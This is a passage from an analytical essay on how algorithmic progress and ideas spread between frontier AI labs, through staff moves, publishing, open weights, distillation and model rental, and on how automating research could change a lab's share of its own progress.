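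Scale also makes a single lab's progress harder to measure. If a lab did no research for a year but trained its next transformer with ten times the compute, the model's advantage over an LSTM would still rise about 2.6-fold on the same pattern. The lab would have made no algorithmic progress over its own previous method. Gundlach and colleagues show that the choice of baseline can turn a growth rate of 63 percent a year into zero. The sensible baseline for estimating a lab's own share of progress is the method it used last time, at the size of the new training run.

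### A model in which everyone shares

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, ask whether developers with small, fixed budgets will eventually match developers whose spending grows exponentially. In their model, better algorithms and cheaper hardware reach everyone at the same rate. The answer then depends on the measure of capability. The gap eventually closes on a test with a maximum score, because both developers approach the maximum, but it never closes on some measures without a maximum, such as METR's time horizon.

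Fogelson and colleagues acknowledge that a leading lab might keep its innovations to itself, and developers with small budgets would then catch up more slowly. But they argue that their long-run result still holds unless shared algorithmic progress falls to zero.

"More slowly" can mean many extra years. Suppose that shared algorithms triple efficiency each year and that a dollar buys 1.4 times as much computing each year. A developer with a fixed budget then increases its effective compute 4.2-fold a year and reaches a thousand times its starting level in 4.8 years. If other labs keep half of the algorithmic progress, counted in doublings, to themselves, this takes 7.8 years. If they keep all of it, the developer gains only from cheaper hardware and needs over 20 years. On a test with a maximum score, the gap still closes eventually, because the paper's theorem requires only that both developers'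 effective compute keep growing exponentially.

So the result is weak evidence about whether automated research will separate labs over the next few years, because the model assumes full sharing and the claim in question is that sharing will become less important. Fogelson and colleagues also note that frontier models may pull ahead for a long time before the gap closes. Their paper isn't independent of the other two, because Neil Thompson of MIT is an author of all three, and Gundlach and Fogelson each worked on two.

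### What automation does to the own share

Hjalmar Wijk, who works on threat modelling at METR, objected to an estimate that automation would make AI research 15 times as fast. He imagined a company that owns 10 percent of the compute used for algorithmic progress and produces 30 percent of the progress it relies on, with the rest coming from other labs, universities and open-source projects. If only this company automates its research, the 15-fold speedup applies to just that 30 percent.

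If we set the company's original pace of algorithmic progress at 1, 0.3 comes from its own research and 0.7 from outside. Automation raises the 0.3 to 4.5 and leaves the 0.7 unchanged. The company now progresses 5.2 times as fast, and its own research accounts for 4.5 ÷ 5.2, or about 87 percent, of that progress.

Wijk did not work through what happens when others automate too. The later rows of this table are our arithmetic, using his numbers:

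| Case | From outside | From own research | Total pace | Own share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 0.7 | 0.3 | 1 | 30% |
| Only this company automates | 0.7 | 4.5 | 5.2 | 87% |
| Everyone automates equally | 10.5 | 4.5 | 15 | 30% |
| Everyone automates, half as much spills over | 5.25 | 4.5 | 9.75 | 46% |
| Everyone automates, nothing spills over | 0 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 100% |

If every lab automates equally and ideas spread as they did before, the company's own share stays at 30 percent. Each lab would still depend on the others as much as it does now, even if AI systems did all of the industry's research. The company's own share rises only if its research speeds up more than the research it learns from, or if a smaller part of that outside research reaches it. In general, the change in this share depends on the company's own speed-up divided by the growth in what it receives from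 outside.

A high own share is not necessarily good for a lab. In the last row, all of the company's progress comes from its own work, but it moves less than a third as fast as it would if ideas still spread. It also moves more slowly than when it was the only company to automate.

This arithmetic is only right if ideas add up. If several labs make the same discovery, each gains nothing from the others' versions, which has the same effect as weaker spillover. Automated researchers may also make copying easier by reading every new paper and testing the promising methods. A lab that automates would then gain more from outside work, so the share of its progress that comes from its own research would rise by less or even fall. The factor of 15 also wouldn't last if ideas get harder to find.

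The share of a lab's progress that comes from its own work has more room to rise if it starts low, but there is little evidence on where it starts. *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027” Don’t Include Open Source AI* quotes an older claim by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, that basically all frontier algorithmic progress happens at labs and that the leading ones have stopped publishing. This claim is about labs as a group, so all of the progress could happen at labs even if each lab got most of its ideas from the others. Own shares may be especially low in China, where Lambert (2026), in *How open model ecosystems compound*, thinks the leading labs' openness could give them a cost advantage, because research and development take most of the compute needed to build a frontier model.

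Wijk guesses that a leader far enough ahead already makes most of its own progress, and that a leader with a smaller lead has rivals close enough to automate at around the same time. If a leader already makes 80 percent of its progress itself, automating before its rivals do speeds up its progress 12.2 times, close to the full factor of 15, but raises that share by only 18 points, to 98 percent. If its rivals automate at the same time, the share may not rise at all.

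The easiest mistake is to apply one lab's multiplier to the whole field's progress. Suppose ten companies each do a tenth of the research, and each can use about 26 percent of what each of the other nine finds. Each company then gets 30 percent of its progress from its own work. Now suppose one company makes its research 15 times as fast, and the others can still use the same fraction of its findings.

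| | Speed-up |
|---|---|
| The company's research | 15× |
| The company's algorithmic progress | 5.2× |
| Each rival's algorithmic progress | 2.1× |
| Average across the ten companies | 2.4× |

The rivals progress about twice as fast even though they automate nothing, and their own shares fall from 30 to 14 percent. A forecast that used 15 for the whole field would be too high by a factor of six.

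## Count the ideas that travel with people

When a rival can use about a quarter of what a lab finds, some of that reaches it through the lab's former employees or people who know current ones. If AI systems take over the research, fewer people may know each result, and less may spread this way. This depends on what knowledge people pass on, how often they change labs and how many of them know each idea.

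### What a person can carry

Someone who changes jobs can bring knowledge of what worked and also of what failed, and papers seldom report failures. Suppose a lab has 20 possible fixes for an unstable training run, and only one works. If it tests them in random order, it will find the right one after 10.5 tests on average. A new colleague who remembers that 15 of them failed at her old lab cuts the average to 3. She may have promised to keep her old employer's secrets, but it would be hard to prove that she had told anyone which fixes to skip.

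Some of what she knows may be tacit, meaning she can use it but would struggle to write it down. She might recognise early that a training run is going wrong without being able to give a rule for it. In *The TEA Set* (1974), the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from written information alone, and they needed contact with people who already had a working one. AI research probably depends less on tacit skill than laser building did, since much of it exists as code that anyone with access can run.

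Ideas also spread through conversations between researchers, which a count of job changes misses. Epoch AI lists gossip among researchers as one way knowledge gets from labs with a lot of compute to labs with little. If a researcher tells a friend at a rival lab only that an approach worked, the friend still learns where to look.

People who leave a lab together to found a company can carry more ideas than the same number who scatter, because together they can reconstruct methods that none of them knew in full. Seven former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, as the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* reports. OpenAI's former chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, now runs Safe Superintelligence, and Thinking Machines Lab started with many former OpenAI staff, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch.

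### What studies of engineers and inventors found

Economists have studied how workers carry ideas between firms in older industries. In *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks* (1999), Almeida and Kogut tracked citations to important semiconductor patents and the careers of the engineers who held them. They found that engineers who moved between firms helped spread knowledge within a region, particularly in Silicon Valley.

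Stoyanov and Zubanov (2012), in *Productivity Spillovers across Firms through Worker Mobility*, used records matching workers to firms in Danish manufacturing to estimate how much the new employer benefits. Firms that hired from more productive firms became more productive a year later, by the equivalent of 0.35 percent a year for an average firm. The gain was larger when the new workers were more educated or skilled. An AI lab might gain much more from one hire, since a single training method can save a large fraction of its compute.

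Law can affect how often people change employers. A non-compete agreement bars an employee from joining a competitor for some time after leaving. Michigan did not enforce these agreements until 1985, when it repealed its ban, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming, in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* (2009), used patents to track inventors' employers there and in other states that still did not enforce non-competes. After the repeal, inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8 percent relative to the other states, and by more among narrow specialists. Patents reveal a move only if the inventor patents again for the new employer, so the estimate leaves out many people.

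Many leading American AI labs are in California, which does not enforce most non-competes. Fallick, Fleischman and Rebitzer, in *Job-Hopping in Silicon Valley* (2006), compared monthly job changes among college-educated men in the computer industry. Those in Silicon Valley changed employers about 40 percent more often than the sample average. Rates were similar in California's other computer clusters, which suggests that state law played some part. But Californians outside the computer industry moved no more often than people elsewhere, so the law can't be the whole explanation.

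These studies establish that people carry useful knowledge between firms. They don't measure what fraction of all spillovers moves this way, so we can't use them to calculate how much spillover would stop if AI systems did the research.

### Moves between AI labs

One researcher can work at several frontier labs. Andrew Tulloch worked at Meta for about 11 years, moved to OpenAI, co-founded Thinking Machines Lab, returned to Meta and left for Anthropic in September 2026, according to InternetUA's *Зірковий дослідник ШІ залишає Meta та переходить до Anthropic* (2026). At OpenAI he worked on GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and o3. His job at Anthropic is to make training and inference more efficient, so any methods he remembers from earlier jobs could contribute directly to Anthropic's algorithmic progress.

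Some people stay at a lab only briefly. Ruoming Pang, who led the development of Apple's foundation models, joined Meta in July 2025 and left for OpenAI seven months later, according to Observer's *Ruoming Pang, Meta’s $200M Superintelligence Hire, Jumps to OpenAI* (2026). Ethan Knight spent only a few weeks at Meta before he went to OpenAI. Luke Metz left OpenAI for Thinking Machines, returned to OpenAI in 2026 and had joined Meta by August, according to Fried's *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz* (2026).

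People also move in both directions between close rivals. Andrea Vallone, who led safety research at OpenAI and contributed to GPT-5, joined Anthropic in January 2026. She reports to Jan Leike, another former OpenAI research leader, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on Anthropic's Claude Code, left in October 2026 and announced about a month later that he had joined OpenAI (Sina's *Claude Code 大牛 Thariq 跳槽 OpenAI* (2026)).

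Keenable's *Frontier AI researcher moves since 2025* (2026) counts 33 publicly reported moves by 31 people among OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Thinking Machines between January 2025 and late August 2026, or about 20 a year. If the five labs had 5,000 human researchers between them, which is only a guess, about 0.4 percent of them would have moved each year.

The true rate is almost certainly higher, because most people who change jobs never make the news. The list also leaves out moves to or from any other company, such as Pang's move from Apple to Meta. A program generated it from public sources and nobody at Keenable checked it, so even the 33 may contain mistakes.

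### How many people know each idea

Suppose each person at a lab has a 10 percent chance of leaving for a rival in any year, and people decide independently. If two people know an idea, the chance that both stay is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the chance that the idea leaves is 19 percent. In general, if k people know an idea, it leaves within a year with probability

1 − 0.9^k

The last column of the table replaces the 10 percent with 1 percent, since nobody outside the labs knows the real figure.

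| People who know the idea | Chance it leaves within a year | Average wait until it leaves | Chance within a year if only 1% leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 99.5% | 2.3 months | 39% |
| 10 | 65% | 11 months | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 4.7 years | 2% |

The average wait matters because a method loses value once someone finds a better one. An idea that takes nearly five years to reach a rival might as well have stayed secret. If 50 people know the idea, its lab gets a head start of only weeks.

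The lab's total headcount doesn't appear in the formula. If knowledge is spread evenly, 50 people know each idea in a lab of 1,000 people who each know a twentieth of its ideas, and also in a lab of 100 people who each know half. If a tenth of the staff leave each year, each idea has a 99.5 percent chance of leaving either lab that year. The smaller lab loses 10 people instead of 100, but each of them takes ten times as large a share of the lab's ideas.

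The number of people who know an idea can also matter more than non-compete law. If non-competes cut mobility by 8 percent, as in Michigan, the chance that an idea known to ten people leaves with at least one of them falls from 65 to 62 percent. If only two people know the idea, the chance is 19 percent even without that cut in mobility.

The 99.5 percent is the chance that at least one rival gets the idea. If people who leave are equally likely to join any of five rivals, a particular rival has a 64 percent chance of getting it within a year. People also don't decide independently. If all 50 would leave only as a group, for example to found a company, the chance of losing the idea in a given year would be 10 percent. Some people who leave will keep their promises, or join a team that has no use for what they know. All of these make the table's second column too high, whereas gossip makes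 it too low.

### Labs are still adding people

Automation could reduce the number of people who carry ideas between labs, most simply by leading labs to employ fewer people. So far, labs' headcounts have grown quickly.

The early figures below come from The Information. Anthropic's recent figures come from its IPO filing, as reported in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI's 2026 figures are less certain because they come from dearhueman's *OpenAI Plans to Nearly Double Staff to 8,000* (2026), an anonymous summary of a Financial Times report.

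| Lab | Period | Staff | Approximate growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Late 2023 to end of 2024 | 300 to 940 | 3× |
| Anthropic | End of 2024 to September 2026 | 940 to 5,300 | 2.7× |
| OpenAI | Late 2023 to March 2026 | 770 to 4,500 | 2.1× |
| OpenAI (plan) | During 2026 | 4,500 to 8,000 | 1.8× |

Google DeepMind, an older organisation, had about 6,700 employees and was growing 1.4-fold a year, according to *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*. However, half of the data points behind that estimate came from a single source. Epoch AI warns against comparing such counts directly, because many OpenAI employees do support work that other parts of Google do for DeepMind.

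Anthropic kept hiring while AI took over most of its programming. Claude wrote 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code in September 2026, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024 (Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*).

Many of the new employees probably don't know any research secrets. In March 2026, research made up 12 percent of open jobs at Anthropic and 7 percent at OpenAI, while sales and related work made up 31 percent and 28 percent, respectively (Denain and Hutcheson, 2026, *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*). These are shares of advertised jobs, and one advertisement may lead to ten hires or none, so they don't show how many human researchers each company already has.

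Still, Anthropic's research staff has probably grown, because its total staff rose 5.6-fold between the end of 2024 and September 2026. The number of human researchers would have fallen only if their share of the staff had dropped by more than that factor, for example from 60 percent to below 11 percent.

No frontier lab appears to have announced that it cut its research staff because AI now does their work. The closest case may be OpenAI's robotics unit. OpenAI broke it up after its general models, including GPT-6 Astra, proved able to control robots directly, according to Sostav's *OpenAI реорганизовала подразделение робототехники и перевела сотрудников в другие отделы*, which cites Fortune. But OpenAI moved the robotics researchers into its main research group, where they may learn about more of the company's methods than before.

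Human work on safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77 percent between January and September 2026, partly through new hires, according to OpenAI. In its staff survey, the median respondent would have traded 40 percent of headcount for coding agents, a share that can serve as a hypothetical cut. If OpenAI dismissed 40 percent of the people who know each idea, an idea known by 50 people would still be known by 30, and the chance of it leaving the company within a year would fall only from 99.5 to 96 percent. For an idea that ten people know at the start, the chance would fall further, from 65 to 47 percent.

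### More ideas than people can learn

The number of people who know each idea can fall even while a lab hires, if AI researchers produce ideas faster than people can learn them. Suppose a lab has 1,000 human researchers and makes 1,000 useful discoveries a year, of which each person learns 50. Its staff then grows 2.7-fold, while AI researchers multiply its discoveries by 10 or by 100. Each person still learns only 50, and that learning is spread as evenly as possible across the discoveries.

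| | Before | 10× the discoveries | 100× the discoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 1,000 | 2,700 | 2,700 |
| Discoveries | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| People who know each one | 50 | 13.5 | 1.35 |
| Share that leaves within a year | 99.5% | 76% | 13% |
| Number that leaves within a year | 995 | 7,600 | 13,000 |

This supports the premise that automation weakens the human route, even if the lab dismisses no one. With 100 times the discoveries, the lab keeps 87 percent of them to itself for at least a year, but rivals receive 13 times as many ideas as before. Their progress through this route may therefore speed up, while the lab that automated speeds up much more.

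The discoveries in this example are all equally valuable, which is unrealistic. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* describes AI research as mostly a search for small and medium gains in network designs, data and infrastructure, and cites an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that a lab's methods become about four times as efficient each year. If that fourfold gain came from 100 equal improvements, each would add only 1.4 percent, and someone who remembered ten could raise a rival's efficiency by 15 percent. If it came from five equal ones, someone who remembered two could raise it by 74 percent.

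AI researchers may push labs further toward the case with 100 small gains, since they can test many minor changes easily. Their results may also be harder for people to take to another lab. An engineer can explain a new way of filtering data in a conversation, but can't reproduce from memory several thousand lines of AI-written code for a particular chip. If the only record of failures is a log that nobody reads, people may never hear about most of them.

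People inside a lab may also tell each other less. The Free Press Journal reports that requests for help on an internal OpenAI channel fell as agents took over debugging. When someone asks a colleague why an experiment broke, the colleague learns about the experiment, and that chance is lost when the question goes to an agent instead.

But a former employee doesn't always need to remember the details. If they can say which kind of change helped and roughly how much, the new lab's AI researchers might work out the rest in a few days. Automation would then make each hint more valuable to a rival, even as it made complete methods harder to remember.

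### The people who remain

A lab whose researchers are mostly AIs will probably still have a few people who know a great deal. People at OpenAI still choose which results to pursue, and anyone making those choices has to know what worked. Suppose 20 people direct all of a lab's research, and each knows half of its most valuable results. Ten people then know each result, so there is a 65 percent chance that at least one of them will leave within a year and take it with them, even if nobody else at the lab has heard of it.

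Rivals would have good reason to pursue those 20 people. Meta reportedly gave Pang a package worth more than $200 million, and InternetUA reports that it offered Tulloch one that could have reached $1.5 billion under certain conditions. If such offers raised each person's chance of leaving from 10 to 30 percent a year, a result known to ten people would have a 97 percent chance of leaving the lab within a year. The lab would then have lost most of the protection it gained when the number of people who knew the result fell from 50 to ten.

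The same lab can pay people to stay. Anthropic's employee share options were worth $98.2 billion more than their exercise price in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK. Employees could already exercise options accounting for $50.1 billion of that, and would normally lose the rest if they left. The part they would lose averages about $9 million for each of 5,300 employees, though the real amounts must vary enormously. The incentive weakens as options vest, and a public listing lets employees sell the shares they already own. Someone who has become rich may then care less about losing the remaining options.

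Labs can also limit who learns what. According to Observer, Meta's superintelligence group includes TBD Lab, a smaller and more secretive unit that builds its next models. If a unit like that limits an idea to ten people instead of 50, the average wait before it leaves the lab rises from 2.3 to 11 months. But the other 40 can't use the idea in their own work or point out flaws in it. AI systems that do research might reduce this loss, since a lab could let them use every result while showing each person only a few.

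Garden leave, when a departing employee stays on the payroll but can't yet start work at a rival, can add more delay. FutureSearch slightly lowered a forecast of senior hiring by new AI labs because of such delays. Three months of garden leave would more than double the wait for an idea that 50 people know, from 2.3 to 5.3 months, but would hardly change the wait for an idea that only two people know.

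### Small labs can leak as much as large ones

It is tempting to conclude that a lab with a small staff must keep its secrets well. Imagine that a lab goes from 1,000 human researchers to 100 because AI systems do the rest of the work. At first, each person knew a twentieth of the ideas, so 50 people knew each one. What happens next depends on how much the remaining 100 know:

| Share of ideas that each person knows | People per idea | Chance an idea leaves within a year |
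|---|---|---|
| A twentieth, as before | 5 | 41% |
| A fifth | 20 | 88% |
| Half | 50 | 99.5% |

A tenfold cut in staff can therefore more than halve the chance or leave it unchanged. People who supervise many AI researchers seem likely to know a larger share of the results than specialists did, so the first row is probably too optimistic for a lab that wants secrecy.

An observer would need to know how many people can read the results of a typical project, how many do, and how often those people leave for rivals to improve on a guess from headcount. A lab could use its permission records to report how many people have access without revealing any of the ideas.

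## Count the ideas that travel without people

An idea can reach a rival even if nobody who knows it leaves the lab or leaks it. The lab may publish it, sell a product that reveals it or have it stolen. The rival may get the method itself, or only what the method produced, such as a model's answers, or only the knowledge that somebody made it work.

### Papers and open weights

A paper can pass on the method itself. Open weights, model parameters that anyone may download, let rivals run a model, study its design and train it further, but they don't reveal the training data or the failed experiments. In 2026 Moonshot, a Chinese lab, released its Kimi K3 model with open weights and a technical report. The Decoder reports that Moonshot claims the new design gives 2.5 times as much intelligence per unit of compute. If that is right, labs with ten times Moonshot's compute can get the same gain,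 which leaves the tenfold gap unchanged.

Much of what labs publish seems to come from those with less compute. DeepSeek published MLA, which reduces the memory a model needs while it generates text, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. Epoch AI points out that the big labs still follow the academic literature and can copy from smaller labs. A leading lab that follows others' published research but publishes little itself gains ideas without sharing many of its own.

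It is harder to establish that frontier labs publish less than they used to. Aschenbrenner's claim that the leading labs have stopped publishing is one former employee's view. Decisions about whether to release model weights are easier to observe, and they have gone both ways. Mark Zuckerberg argued for open models in 2024, but Meta released Muse Spark only through an API in April 2026, with plans to offer open versions eventually. Alibaba has leaned toward closed releases, while Baidu gave up its commitment to closed models after DeepSeek's success. Counting papers wouldn't settle the question either, since a lab can publish more every year and still leave out the methods that give it an advantage.

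Automation may give labs less reason to publish. Human researchers often want people outside their lab to know about their work, and some would turn down a job that barred them from publishing, but automated researchers don't need a reputation. Hyperdimensional expects automated research to take place "almost entirely behind closed doors". However, automated researchers can test published methods quickly, so each published paper may be more useful to its readers.

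Open models give a rough measure of how fast capability spreads. Epoch AI found that between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones, or 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it took the best open model available and found the most recent date when the best model of any kind was not significantly better. This test is lenient, because the open model counts as level if it comes out ahead in as few as 5 percent of simulated re-scorings. If its score has to be higher, the lag is six months. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out in January 2026 and scored 148.2, so on the stricter test it had not caught up with GPT-5, which scored 150 and was almost six months old.

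The lag also depends on the period and the test. Epoch AI earlier estimated a lag of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open models trail by about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers work harder at the public ones.

### Knowing that something works

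Suppose a lab is considering a new training method that would cost $100 million to develop and bring in $1 billion if it worked. The lab puts the chance of success at 5 percent, so the expected return is $50 million and it does nothing. Then a rival announces a product that could hardly exist without a similar method. The lab raises its estimate to 60 percent, which makes the expected return $600 million, and it starts work the same week without having learned anything about how the method works.

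Epoch AI calls this a "four minute mile" effect, after the running record that others soon matched once someone broke it. A small academic team nearly reproduced AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release, although little about it was public. Several labs followed within months after OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek trained its R1 model with about a tenth of o1's compute, but its figure for o1 is a guess.

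These cases don't isolate the effect of the announcement, because some followers may already have been working on reasoning models, and some may have learned from former OpenAI staff or from o1's answers. Even a lab that knew exactly what to do on the first day would need time to train a new model, perhaps three months in Epoch AI's example.

Automated research should help labs reproduce each other's results faster, since AI researchers can try many ways to reach a result known to be possible. But this works only for results that outsiders can see. If a lab halves the cost of running its models but keeps its prices the same, customers won't notice. Much of what AI researchers find may be similarly hard to see from outside. Rivals know about the savings from GPT-5.6's kernel rewrites because OpenAI wrote a post about them.

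### Training on a rival's answers

In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually a larger one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes it as a cheap way to transfer skills between models. Labs distill their own models to make smaller versions. A rival can distill a lab's model by asking it many questions and training its own model on the answers. The rival's model then gains some of the original's abilities, but the rival doesn't learn the methods behind them.

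Three Chinese labs used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). In June, Anthropic accused operators linked to Alibaba of extracting 28 million responses, as Ofonagoro reported in *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses* (2026).

We can judge whether these numbers are large by converting them into tokens. Epoch AI thinks MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens, or about 7,700 for each of its 13 million exchanges. The table applies that average to the others, though their exchanges may have been much shorter or longer.

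| Accused party | Exchanges | Tokens at 7,700 each |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 1.2 billion |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 26 billion |
| MiniMax | 13 million | 100 billion |
| Alibaba-linked operators | 28 million | 216 billion |

Developers can distil DeepSeek-R1 with about 4 billion tokens, so every campaign except DeepSeek's would have produced more than enough tokens for a similar distillation. At an assumed price of $15 per million tokens, 100 billion tokens would cost $1.5 million, or about 1 percent of what MiniMax spent on R&D compute in a year.

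The accusers compete with the accused, and Anthropic uses its findings to argue for export controls on chips. Moonshot denied in July that Kimi K3 came from distillation. The White House accused it anyway, but OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought it was too early to tell, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. In September, OpenAI linked people associated with Moonshot to a July campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. OpenAI counted 16,000 requests from over 4,000 users but did not establish that the attempts worked, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*.

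Other labs can get access to a new model's outputs very quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

The gain from distillation is harder to measure. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, which would narrow a tenfold gap in compute without closing it. Distillation works less well for much smaller models. DeepSeek-R1 scores 79.8 percent on AIME, a mathematics competition, while a model distilled from it with 32 billion parameters scores 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion scores 28.9 percent.

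A rival also can't copy answers that the model never gives. Kimi K3 did far worse than American models in cyber tests by Britain's AISI, which had switched off the American models' safeguards. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain the gap, since Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests and few such answers would have reached the training data. But *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since warned that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese lab Z.ai, rivals Claude Mythos at hacking. If Anthropic is right, filters on Claude's answers did not keep that ability from a rival for long, however Z.ai got it.

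MiniMax and Moonshot both concentrated on coding and tool use, which an automated AI researcher needs. A lab that distils these abilities can run better AI researchers on its own chips to work on its algorithms, so automation makes distillation more valuable. The lab still has to do much of the work itself, because good reasoning usually takes large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error.

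### Renting the leader's AI researchers

A rival can also skip the copying and pay to use the leader's model for research. A lab that sells a model good enough to do the lab's own research is selling research labour to anyone who can pay, whereas no lab would have hired out its best scientists to a competitor in 2020. The model can fix the rival's training code, design its experiments and analyse the results, and the rival owns the findings. The leader's past algorithmic progress therefore raises the rival's research output, even though the leader's methods stay secret.

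We can use the formula of Cunningham and colleagues to estimate how much a lab would gain by renting the best closed model instead of relying on the best open one, which is about 8 points behind on the Epoch Capabilities Index. In the formula, γ determines how many extra AI researchers a more capable model is equivalent to. Switching to the closed model would be like having 11 times as many AI researchers on the same chips if γ is 0.3, and 3.3 times as many if it is 0.15.

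But the renter pays much more than the chips cost. Anthropic took in about $6.80 for each dollar it spent on serving customers, so dividing the renter's spending by 6.8 gives a better estimate of the chips' cost.

| | γ = 0.3 | γ = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| AI labour from a model 8 points better, same compute | 11× | 3.3× |
| AI labour per dollar after a 6.8-fold markup | 1.6× | 0.5× |
| Gap at which renting breaks even | 6.4 points | 12.8 points |

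At 14 points a year, the break-even gaps are about 5 and 11 months. A lab further behind than that does better to rent, while a closer rival does better to run its own model. This assumes that both models need the same compute per copy, that a single average markup applies to research use, and that the rival can get chips.

Many labs can't get as many chips as they want, which makes renting AI researchers more attractive because they run on the seller's chips. If the imaginary lab rented all its AI researchers, it could move its 12 units of research inference compute to experiments, raising its experiment compute from 42 units to 54. With an elasticity of 0.525, its research effort would rise by about 14 percent, even if the rented AI researchers were no better than its own.

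The median researcher at OpenAI used inference worth about $600,000 a year at October's rate. If a rival's 100 human researchers each used that much, it would pay $60 million a year, more than 40 percent of MiniMax's yearly spending on R&D compute. The rival might not need that much. Mink points out in *OpenAI’s research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage* that OpenAI's figures don't establish what another organisation would have to spend or what it would get for each dollar.

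A lab that rents a competitor's AI researchers also has to give them its code and results. A contract can forbid the competitor from reading or training on this material, but the lab may still hesitate to put its best ideas on the competitor's servers. It might then rent AI researchers for routine engineering and use its own, weaker ones for its most promising work.

The seller would struggle to block this kind of use without blocking others. Anthropic looks for distillation by its pattern, such as tens of thousands of similar prompts aimed at one narrow ability, but an AI researcher repairing a rival's data pipeline looks much like one repairing a bank's. The seller therefore has to control who gets the model and when.

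### Delayed release and refusal of service

A lab's simplest control is to use a new model internally before selling it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, first to selected organisations, with wider access planned for the following days. It was already restricting internal work with Astra on 7 August, so it had the model at least 27 days before any customer.

The next table shows how much a delay helps the leader if its models improve by 14 points a year and γ is 0.3. The last two columns give the resulting advantage in research effort, first with the imaginary lab's elasticity of 0.15 for AI researchers and then with 0.5.

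| Delay before sale | Capability gap | AI labour, same compute | Effort at 0.15 | Effort at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 1.4× | 1.05× | 1.2× |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 2.9× | 1.17× | 1.7× |
| 6 months | 7 points | 8.2× | 1.37× | 2.9× |

A month's delay in releasing a model hardly matters while AI researchers account for little of the research budget. It matters more as research becomes automated, so labs may have more and more reason to wait. Customers also need time to learn how to use a model well. Mink expects people inside a lab to keep a head start in assigning tasks and deciding when to step in, even after the model goes on sale.

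A lab can also refuse to serve whole countries. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Resellers get around this, and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. In a ten-day period, Moonshot sent almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 such accounts, according to an Anthropic report that Tom's Hardware describes. This access can end suddenly, so it is a poor basis for a research programme that has to run for months.

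OpenAI's decision on Cursor is an example of a lab refusing one company. Cursor is a coding tool that lets developers use several labs' models. SpaceX, which had merged with Elon Musk's AI company xAI in February 2026, agreed in June to buy Cursor's maker for $60 billion in shares and completed the purchase in August, Shah and Kalia reported for Reuters. The purchase made a long-standing OpenAI customer part of a rival. SpaceX's AI unit was already training a model jointly with Cursor's maker, according to Fortune (2026).

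On 28 August, OpenAI gave notice that it would end the contract and proposed a shutoff date of 12 November. Cursor could keep the existing models for those 76 days but would get no new ones, including Astra. OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) says the company made the decision because it could not be confident that SpaceX would keep to OpenAI's terms of service, and cites Musk's admission under oath that xAI had broken them. IDC's *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) treats the withdrawal as a competitive move that helps Codex, and both explanations may be true.

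The case shows that a lab will give up a large customer once a rival owns it, and that it cuts off access to its newest models first. It isn't direct evidence about rented AI researchers, because OpenAI didn't accuse Cursor of using its models for AI research. The refusal is also incomplete. IDC notes that developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor with their own API keys.

One lab's refusal to sell to a rival does little harm if another lab sells an equally good model. If all the leading labs refuse, the rival can still download the best open model, so it loses at most the gap between that model and the best one on sale. A gap of 8 points corresponds to the factor of 3.3 to 11 in AI labour, before the markup. Refusal would hurt the rival more if open models fell further behind.

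### Suppliers, clouds and evaluators

Labs share many suppliers. The training-data companies that sell to most of the big labs learn which tasks each lab wants its models to practise. Even if they keep every contract confidential, they can offer the next customer something similar. A cloud company may not be able to read a lab's work, but it can see how many chips the lab uses and when a large run starts. Even a rival can be a supplier, as when Anthropic agreed in 2026 to use SpaceX's computing capacity. Outside evaluators often test a model before its release and learn what it can do, though seldom how the lab trained it.

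Most of what passes this way is probably hints about research direction, and there is little public evidence on how much they help. Automation might reduce the flow if automated researchers write the training tasks that labs now buy from outside, but it also increases labs' need for chips from the same few companies.

### Written records, theft and accidents

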